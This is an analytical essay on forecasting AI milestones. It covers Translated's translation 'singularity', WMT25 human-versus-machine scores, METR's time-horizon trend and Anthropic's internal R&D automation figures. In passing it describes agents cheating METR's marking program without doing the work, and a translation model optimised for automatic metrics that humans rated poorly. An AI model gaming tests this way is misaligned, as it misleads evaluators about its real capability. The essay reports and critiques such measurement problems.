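Since 2025 there has been a more direct way to test the inference, because some machines now score higher than professional translators. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which people judge the output of many systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report human judgements for 16 language pairs. For 14 of them, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. In 15 pairs, the entries included a translation from a professional agency. These are some of the scores, which are comparable within a row but not between rows:

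| Direction | Human translation | Best machine | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Algharb |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, equalled or beat it in ten. One of the ten is Maasai, where Gemini officially ranks above the human with a score of only 9.8 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues call machine translation into Maasai largely unusable. Matching a person's work means little if that work also scored badly, or if the judges could not agree on which translations were good, and for Maasai they hardly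 agreed.

Algharb's developers adapted it from a language model with 14 billion parameters. Shy-hunyuan-MT, with 7 billion, scored 80.2 from English into Russian, almost ten points above the agency. Both are small models by current standards, adapted for translation, and it would be odd to call either of them AGI. So a machine can outscore a professional translation without general intelligence, at least on these texts and in these languages.

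The human translations used as the standard could have been better. Kocmi and colleagues note that the agencies' translations contain errors and don't get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation may get. They also note that the annotators' taste may have affected the scores. One annotator did all the Czech–German scoring. Translated's forecast is about top professionals, who might have done better than the agencies did.

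Some evidence does support the company's view. Translated points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, for translation, so work on translation did lead towards more general AI. General models also tend to translate well. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of translations for the 2026 WMT contest by picking one candidate for each document from seven models. Human judges scored the picks from a leading general model within two points of the strongest systems, and the picks from a small model specialised in translation 14 to 17 points below them.

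Broad ability seems to help with translation, and a system that could not translate would be hard to call AGI. But the forecast depends on the reverse inference, that a system that translates well has broad ability, and Algharb is a counterexample.

### Equal time, equal quality, equal intelligence

Translated has used "singularity" to mean equal editing time and AI equalling human intelligence. In *The Future of AI Translation*, the company also uses it to mean equal quality, the point at which a machine's translations are indistinguishable from those of a top human translator. The company doesn't seem to hold the view about intelligence very firmly, since it also wrote in its 2022 report that machines "won't ever replace humans".

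Equal editing time does not guarantee equal quality. Translated warns translators about a "fluency trap", in which an editor can easily overlook a language model's mistakes because the sentences are well formed. An overlooked error takes no time to correct, so it lowers TTE just as a correct translation would. Average TTE could therefore fall if an engine improved in style but not in accuracy. A similar effect may explain why the reviewers in the Czech experiment by Zouhar and colleagues spent less time on the machine's text than on the human's but marked more serious errors in it.

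Time per word also depends heavily on who is checking. The WMT25 annotators, who marked errors without correcting them, took between 0.3 seconds per source word (English to Ukrainian) and 1.5 seconds (English to Chinese and to Russian). Kocmi and colleagues report that the annotators' speed did not predict how well they agreed with one another. One second per word may be right for approving a perfect sentence in Matecat, but it does not apply to all checking.

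A good proxy measure changes with the ability of interest and with little else. For a forecast, this must hold all the way to the threshold, which is harder to check because the past data come from below it. Kanojia and colleagues show how a proxy can fail near the top. They examined three automatic measures of translation quality, which agreed closely with one another over a large pool of translations, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. Among the translations that people had rated best, the measures' correlations with the human scores were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), so two of the three were almost no help in ranking good translations.

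Proxies also fail when developers optimise for them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic measures in all but one of the WMT25 language pairs, but human judges ranked it lower in most of them. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers had used similar measures as the reward in training. From English into Egyptian Arabic, it came first on the automatic measures, but human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100 and the human translation 78.5. Systems in that pair tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and automatic measures often don't check which language a translation is in. When Kanojia and colleagues used two such measures to choose the best translations into Kazakh, 51 of the 198 chosen were in Russian.

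A professional translator would notice Russian at once, so TTE is a much better proxy than these. It is weak at detecting well-written mistakes, which should become more common as engines improve.

### From editing time to errors per thousand words

After 2022, Translated used errors per thousand words as its headline figure. The 2022 report had put this at about 50 for machine translation, 10 after a top translator had reviewed it, and 5 after a second professional had also reviewed it. In November 2024, Translated announced that its new model, Lara, made 2.4 errors per thousand words.

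On the 2022 scale, Lara's raw output therefore contained half as many errors as text that two professionals had corrected. Yet the same announcement did not claim that the company had reached the singularity, only that more computing power in 2025 would help it "approach language singularity further". A year later, Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding* (2025) described a newer model, Lara Think, as "approaching single-pass human translation quality" for user-generated content in the most widely spoken languages. A single human pass left ten errors in 2022, so Lara would already have been far past that point if the scale had stayed the same.

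The texts probably differed. Lara Translate counted errors in chats, reviews and product descriptions, while the 2022 report doesn't say what its figures cover. The counting may have changed as well. Lara Translate's chart of progress towards "language singularity" includes a "typical machine translation system", but its scale ends at 12 errors. The typical figure in 2022 was 50. Either ordinary engines had improved at least fourfold in about two years, the texts were easier, or the reviewers were more lenient.

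Another test on the same page gives a rough check on the figure of 2.4 errors per thousand words. Three professionals judged Lara's translations of sentences from tourism, finance and technology, and a majority found 65% of them suitable for professional use. (Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o got between 54% and 58%.) If errors fall at random and one error makes a sentence unsuitable, the share of suitable 20-word sentences is e^(−20r), where r is the number of errors per word. At the advertised rate, that share would be about 95%. A share of 65% implies about 21 errors per thousand words, nine times the advertised rate. The two results don't contradict each other, because business texts are harder than chats and reviewers can reject a sentence for its style, but 2.4 can't be a general measure of Lara's quality.

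Error counts also depend on who counts them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professionals rechecked translations that WMT annotators had already marked. The WMT annotations covered only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. At that rate, a text with 11 errors per thousand words would be recorded as having about 2. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators scored 47% in a WMT25 test of locating errors, while the best automatic systems scored 9–13%. A score of 100% would mean a perfect match with the reference marking. Lara Translate's comparison with human translators is more reliable than its absolute numbers, because the same reviewers judged both the human and the machine translations without knowing which was which.

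None of this fills the gap in the published TTE figures after 2022. Fixing an error can take a second or a minute, so there is no way to convert errors per thousand words into seconds per word.

### The Lara 3 evaluation

In July 2026 Translated changed its measure again, this time to evaluate Lara 3. Three professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, reviewed the output of five systems side by side without knowing which system was which. The systems were Lara 3, Google Translate, DeepL and the general-purpose models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers marked each translation Good or Bad for its professional purpose, and a translation passed if at least two of the three marked it Good. Any number of the systems could pass on the same sentence.

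Lara 3 had the highest pass rate, both on texts from WMT25 and on 200 business sentences translated into 21 languages. Translated says it was "edging out" the two general models on the WMT texts and led in every language pair on the business sentences. A specialised model beat two far more versatile ones, which is another reason not to treat translation as a measure of generality.

A pass rate can't be converted into a point on the TTE curve. In terms of the earlier formula, it gives a rough idea of how many sentences need an edit, but not of how long the edits take. Suppose two engines both pass on 80% of sentences, and approval takes one second per word. If the first engine's failures need a quick correction, taking two seconds per word in total, its average editing time is 1.2 seconds per word. If the second engine's failures need rewriting, taking eight seconds per word, its average is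 2.4.

The comparison also can't show whether Lara 3 translates as well as a professional, because none of the five competitors was a person. WMT25 did include human translations, but of the six languages in Translated's forecast, only German and Italian were target languages in the human evaluation, and Italian was the one pair without a human translation. The organisers are not entirely disinterested, since some work for Google, Microsoft and Cohere, and Google's and Cohere's models took part. They did publish all the judgements, so others can check them. Translated has published Lara 3's WMT translations, which is more than it did for TTE. Its guide advises buyers to be as sceptical of the guide's own comparisons as of anyone else's, and not to rely on public test sets such as WMT, because their texts may have leaked into a model's training data. By July 2026 the WMT25 texts had been public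 for months.

The 2026 contest is less useful for comparing machines with people. WMT (2026) told participants in its quality-scoring task that any reference translations would be machine output that people had corrected or software had selected. However, Kanojia and colleagues found 1,363 passages for which someone had written a translation from scratch, and used them to rank 30 systems by how similar their output was to a reference. The ranking agreed with the human judges' about as well when the reference was machine-made (0.83) as when it was the human translation (0.82). But machine-made references can still mislead. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them, ranked first by similarity to them but eighth with the human judges.

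### Can anyone still score the 2022 forecast?

Judged by editing time alone, translation as good as a professional's would show that general AI had arrived, and the forecast date is near. The missing yearly averages would show whether the linear trend had continued, but not whether the singularity had arrived. That requires a comparison with the time taken to edit colleagues' work, which Translated has not published.

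The company could get these figures fairly easily, given that it has already logged two billion edits. It could mix unlabelled human translations into the Matecat queue and record the time spent on every sentence, including those the translator leaves alone. If editing times vary between sentences with a standard deviation of two seconds per word, 3,200 human translations and 3,200 machine translations would be enough to measure the difference to within about a tenth of a second per word. It would take more if a few translators edited most of the sentences.

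Separate reviewers should then count the errors left in the finished texts, again without knowing which began as machine translations. If editing times were equal but more errors remained in the machine translations, the forecast would be right about time but wrong about quality. The same reviewers could check a sample of machine translations from 2022 to show how much of the fall from 50 errors to 2.4 was real.

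If AGI means AI that equals human intelligence, passing the test could not show that it had arrived, because a model the size of Algharb might well pass the whole test. Failing it would still be evidence that a system was not AGI.

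## How are dates calculated from tests of known difficulty?

Translated's editing times could change because of the engine, the translators or the texts, and outsiders can't separate the three. A test avoids much of this problem because the tasks stay the same while the AI changes. The best-known trend from a test is in METR's time horizons.

### From a stopwatch to a trend line

METR starts with a set of tasks, which for most of 2026 contained 228, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They range from questions that take one second to programming jobs that take more than 20 hours. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail.

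Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, are then timed doing the tasks, and each task's length is the mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, reports that METR has no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, several times each. An agent is a model plus software that lets it run commands and edit files. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, in which the agent gets past the marking program without doing the work.

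For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely.

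For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β roughly 0.6. The curve then gives a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. To find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, one solves the formula for t:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

That comes to about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates before this step, so the exponential trend can't be an artifact of the logistic curves.

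### What the test controls

In tests of known difficulty, every model gets the same tasks and the same marking, so a change in who uses the AI can't affect the results. Such a change probably did affect the results from Anthropic's logs of Claude Code. The difficulty of each task is measured using people who work without the AI, so it can't be affected by practice at correcting machine output, which may have lowered Translated's average.

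The control isn't perfect. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the software that runs the tests. GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on the same tasks with the old software, though the difference was small compared with the other uncertainties. METR also re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

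### Seven months, then four, then 3.6

METR published its first trend in March 2025. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes. METR's month-long threshold of 167 working hours is 179 times as long, or 7.5 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in 52 months, in mid-2029. METR got a date around 2030 because it extended its fitted line instead of starting from the newest model.

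Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the line began:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(For the models before 2023, the last column reuses the old results.)

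The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days mostly because the tasks changed. On the old set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 289 minutes, a difference of 5.7 doublings over 32 months. On the new set, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes, a difference of 6.5 doublings, because the new tasks were harder for the older model and easier for the newer one. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty but considers it better overall.

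In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

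Progress has not suddenly become twice as fast. In January, a trend line starting in 2023 already showed most of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 4.3 months (131 days). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides independent evidence that progress did speed up, though perhaps only in some fields. It found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, because computers can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to rule one out.

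### The month-long task, recalculated

In spring 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. From there to the threshold is

log2(167 / 16) = 3.4 doublings

At seven months each, they take two years, so the calculated date is spring 2028. At 3.6 months each, they take one year, and the date is spring 2027. Here is the same sum from three starting points, counting GPT-6 Astra's working week as 40 hours:

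| Starting point | Doublings left | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56 minutes, February 2025 | 7.5 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2027 |
| Claude Mythos Preview: 16 hours, spring 2026 | 3.4 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra: 40 hours, by September 2026 | 2.1 | Late 2027 | Spring 2027 |

If a doubling time is right, the calculated date should stay roughly the same as new models come out. At seven months per doubling, the date became more than a year and a half earlier between the first row and the last, so seven months is too slow for the models since early 2025. At 3.6 months, the date hardly moved, but METR estimated that doubling time after most of these models had appeared, so a model released in 2027 would be a fairer test.

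Spring 2027 is therefore the better estimate from this method, provided the trend holds for two more doublings. If the same trend continued, tasks that take a person a full year would follow 13 months later, in spring 2028.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. By early 2026 the leading models were passing nearly all of the tasks, which is called saturation, and the estimates became much less precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added that model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

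Results at this end of the scale depend on few tasks. None of the 228 was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that were eight hours or longer. When METR removed the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. With so few long tasks, being good at one type of problem can add several hours to a model's horizon.

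The shape of the curve matters more here too. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

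The longer tasks added in November raise the limit on what the test can measure, but it is harder to measure how long they take people. METR typically has about four people attempt a task. For a single month-long task, that would require 668 hours of paid skilled work, and some of the four would probably fail. Estimating the time is cheaper but less accurate. METR calculates that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 160 hours could easily take 40.

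### Two re-analyses from autumn 2026

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this assumption on 26 models. It replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. It also used item-response theory, which estimates from exam results how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. Here the models are the candidates, and a task counts as hard if even strong models fail it.

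The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes, perhaps because both usually need only a few steps. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On all 12 of the two statisticians' scores, the new curves predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight line did. The biggest corrections were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their estimates moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided.

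Item-response theory also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human times. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's chart therefore seems to closely track general ability at these tasks, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

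Their result is less reassuring for the month-long task, because they see no reason to expect the relationship to stay straight beyond the tasks that anyone has measured. If there is another flat stretch between 40 and 167 hours, models will cross it quickly and the date will come early, but the achievement will mean less than it seems to. A steep stretch would make the date later.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the times people take to complete METR's tasks. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from two or three people or from an estimate. Carrying that uncertainty through the whole calculation widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Including the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because counting only successful attempts underestimates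 the length of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the date but not the doubling time. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months.

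METR has also looked at errors in the human times, and its correction goes in the opposite direction. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The error is largest for the longest tasks, so correcting it would make the trend line less steep. But a 30% cut is only about half a doubling, and there were more than seven doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the doubling time would lengthen by only about 7%.

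The growth rate on this kind of task is fairly reliable, although the horizon of any single model could be wrong by a factor of two. The growth rate could still be too low if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would take an average professional longer than METR's figures suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR has not published.

### Outside software

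In 2025, METR applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. For visual computer use, in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If the gap has stayed the same and these horizons also double every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long horizons in visual computer use 19 to 24 months after it does in software, between late 2028 and spring 2029. At seven months per doubling, it would reach them in 2031 or 2032.

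The method hardly works in domains where the time a person needs for a task only weakly predicts whether an AI will succeed. METR found this for questions about videos, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* cites a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of tasks from ordinary jobs. If long tasks are no harder for an AI than short ones, the success curve is flat and its 50% point means very little.

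Trends are even harder to measure for work that needs judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On test design, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

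METR's trend comes almost entirely from work like writing a large program to a fixed specification, which limits what the spring 2027 date covers. The date may not apply to work like choosing a research direction, even though that can also take a scientist a month.

### Why a month-long horizon is not a month of delegated work

The spring 2027 date doesn't imply that a manager could from then on give an AI a month's work, even in software, and expect to get it back finished.

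The obvious problem with a 50% horizon is that the model fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. If β stays at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours has an 80% horizon of 17 hours, about two working days, and a 90% horizon of just over four hours. The steeper curves that METR tried would make the 80% and 90% horizons longer. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

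Running an agent again after it fails often doesn't help. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager therefore can't rely on running the agent five times and picking the best answer, and may not know in advance which third a task belongs to.

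An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose that a job takes an employee 167 hours, that checking the agent's version takes 24, and that the employee starts from scratch whenever the agent fails. The average time is then 24 + 0.5 × 167 = 107.5 hours, which is 36% less. If checking takes 83.5 hours or more, the agent saves no time. Checking might take minutes for a program with a complete set of automatic tests, but it could take weeks for a market analysis or a redesign of a company's database.

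The human times also come from people who are new to the job. METR compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors, who have to learn things that an experienced employee already knows. A task that takes them a month might take the person who normally does it a week or two, so a horizon of 167 hours corresponds to less than a month of that person's work.

Most jobs don't consist of month-long tasks. METR counts a task as long only if the work can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task. An employee's month may include 50 small jobs, several meetings and a change of plan in the third week. Some of this work is easier for an AI than a single month-long task, and some of it, such as finding out what a client really wants, isn't in the test. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially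 when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic marker.

How much worse agents do in real work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. Naam used an index of other tests to extend the scale to September 2026, which gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours and some of the tasks employees give an AI may be impossible for anyone. Even if these problems account for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is more than tenfold.

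## Can records of AI use inside laboratories date the automation of AI research?

METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can manage, but not how much of a company's work it does. The amount of work matters more for forecasting the automation of AI research. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress could speed up, and any date calculated from an older trend would be too late. The companies that build the models have the best evidence. Anthropic began to publish some of its own in 2026, and within two months forecasters had used the numbers to estimate dates.

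Many of these dates are for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines SAR as roughly the point at which a company would choose its automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced the index on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates the work of developing a model on a six-level scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. Level 0 means no AI. At the next levels, AI first assists people and then collaborates with them. At level 4, labelled "AI leads", Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. Level 5 is full automation.

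Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 specific kinds of task at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

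In August 2025, AI's role in most of the work was to assist. A year later, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. It led 26%, up from under 1% in February 2026, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

### A date from two points

The index has no threshold for SAR, so suppose for the sake of illustration that the milestone is 90% AI-led work. Taking February as 1% and August as 26%, a straight line gives

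(26 − 1) / 6 = 4.17 percentage points a month

(90 − 26) / 4.17 = 15.4 months

and a date in November 2027.

A share can't go above 100%, though, and new technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve. On such a curve the odds (the share that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by the same factor every month. The odds rose from 1/99 to 26/74 in six months, a factor of 35, or 1.81 a month. A share of 90% means odds of 9, so they have to grow by another factor of 26. At 1.81 a month that takes five and a half months, so the date is about February 2027, nine months earlier than the straight line gives.

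The website Globaia, which redrew Anthropic's chart, lists the monthly figures, and they don't settle which curve is right:

| Month in 2026 | Published share | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1% | 1% | 1% |
| March | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| April | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| May | 12% | 14% | 6% |
| June | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| July | 22% | 22% | 16% |
| August | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| November | | 39% | 67% |

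The line is too high in March and April, and the S-curve is too low from May to July. Starting from May's 12% instead of February's 1% moves the S-curve's date from February to June 2027 and the line's from November to October. The S-curve depends more on the starting point because 3% is only two points above 1% but has about three times the odds. By November the curves differ by 28 points, so one more figure from Anthropic should be enough to tell them apart.

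Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project extended Anthropic's graph of the shares at the various levels and got SAR in late 2027. Their calculation leaves out the effect of automation on the speed of research, which would make the date earlier, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Anthropic says it would expect its own numbers to shift if companies agreed to pace development. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made a similar projection, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

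### Would 90% AI-led work be the milestone?

Records of AI use inside laboratories probably can't date the automation of AI research. At level 4 a person still makes the request and approves the result, so a company that reached 90% would still need its researchers to do both. SAR also requires AI to do the remaining 10%, which may well be the hardest part. Epoch AI has rated 62 tasks in AI research on the same scale. According to Globaia, AI already leads in writing code, launching training runs and reviewing code, while choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power are still at level 1, where AI helps people think but people make the decisions. Epoch AI describes these ratings as best guesses.

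An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how AI-led work can fall short of what a superhuman researcher would do. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, in 800 combined hours of work and for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. An index like Anthropic's would presumably count this as AI-led work, but a superhuman researcher would also have had to notice that the problem was worth solving.

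Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental, so setting the direction is a small part of the work, and that Claude may be getting better at that part too. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, then asked its models for a better next step. In November 2025 the best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and in April 2026 another model beat it 64% of the time. This is weak evidence of research judgement, because Anthropic picked moments when it knew the researcher had chosen badly, and it used another Claude as the judge.

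SAR could also arrive before the index reaches 90%. The definition compares what AI could do alone with what people could do alone, and records of current practice can't show what would happen if the people left. A company might keep using people for work that AI could lead, out of caution or habit.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines "full automation of AI R&D" as the point at which the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of technical progress. She calls the 25% arbitrary and warns that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. Adequacy, a much easier milestone, requires only that AI can make some progress alone, however slowly.

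### Dates from what staff say

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12.

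Lifland and colleagues fitted an exponential to self-reported uplift, which put SAR in mid-2028. The two numbers above are enough for a rough version of this calculation. A rise from 4 to 12 in just under eight months means a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, uplift would reach 50 in September 2027 and 200 in mid-2028. Either level could be the threshold for SAR, since nobody knows how much uplift it corresponds to. The AI Futures Project thinks that uplift may grow faster than exponentially and that the self-reports may be too high.

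There are good reasons to doubt the self-reports. Anthropic itself expected the true figure for March to be somewhat below 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. When METR ran its own survey, it warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

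Timing people with and without AI would be better, but it has become hard. In February 2026, METR reported that more and more developers were refusing to take part in its trial because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured speed-up is too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long any one task had taken.

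Counting code doesn't help much either. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026), in a July analysis of researcher uplift, showed that two very different situations could explain this increase. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with the extra code worth little because other parts of their work hold researchers up. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, and researchers wrote more because the extra code was so valuable.

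### METR goes inside

METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

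The published part of the case is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

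METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

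Outsiders can examine the slope but cannot verify its cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is believable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

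Even the slope is open to interpretation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. Unreleased models' scores are evidence against a jump with no acceleration. The difference between a jump and acceleration matters for dating because a jump doesn't repeat. Globaia cites a calculation by writers at the publication Scheme that superintelligence would come around 2030, not in 2027, if a bigger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

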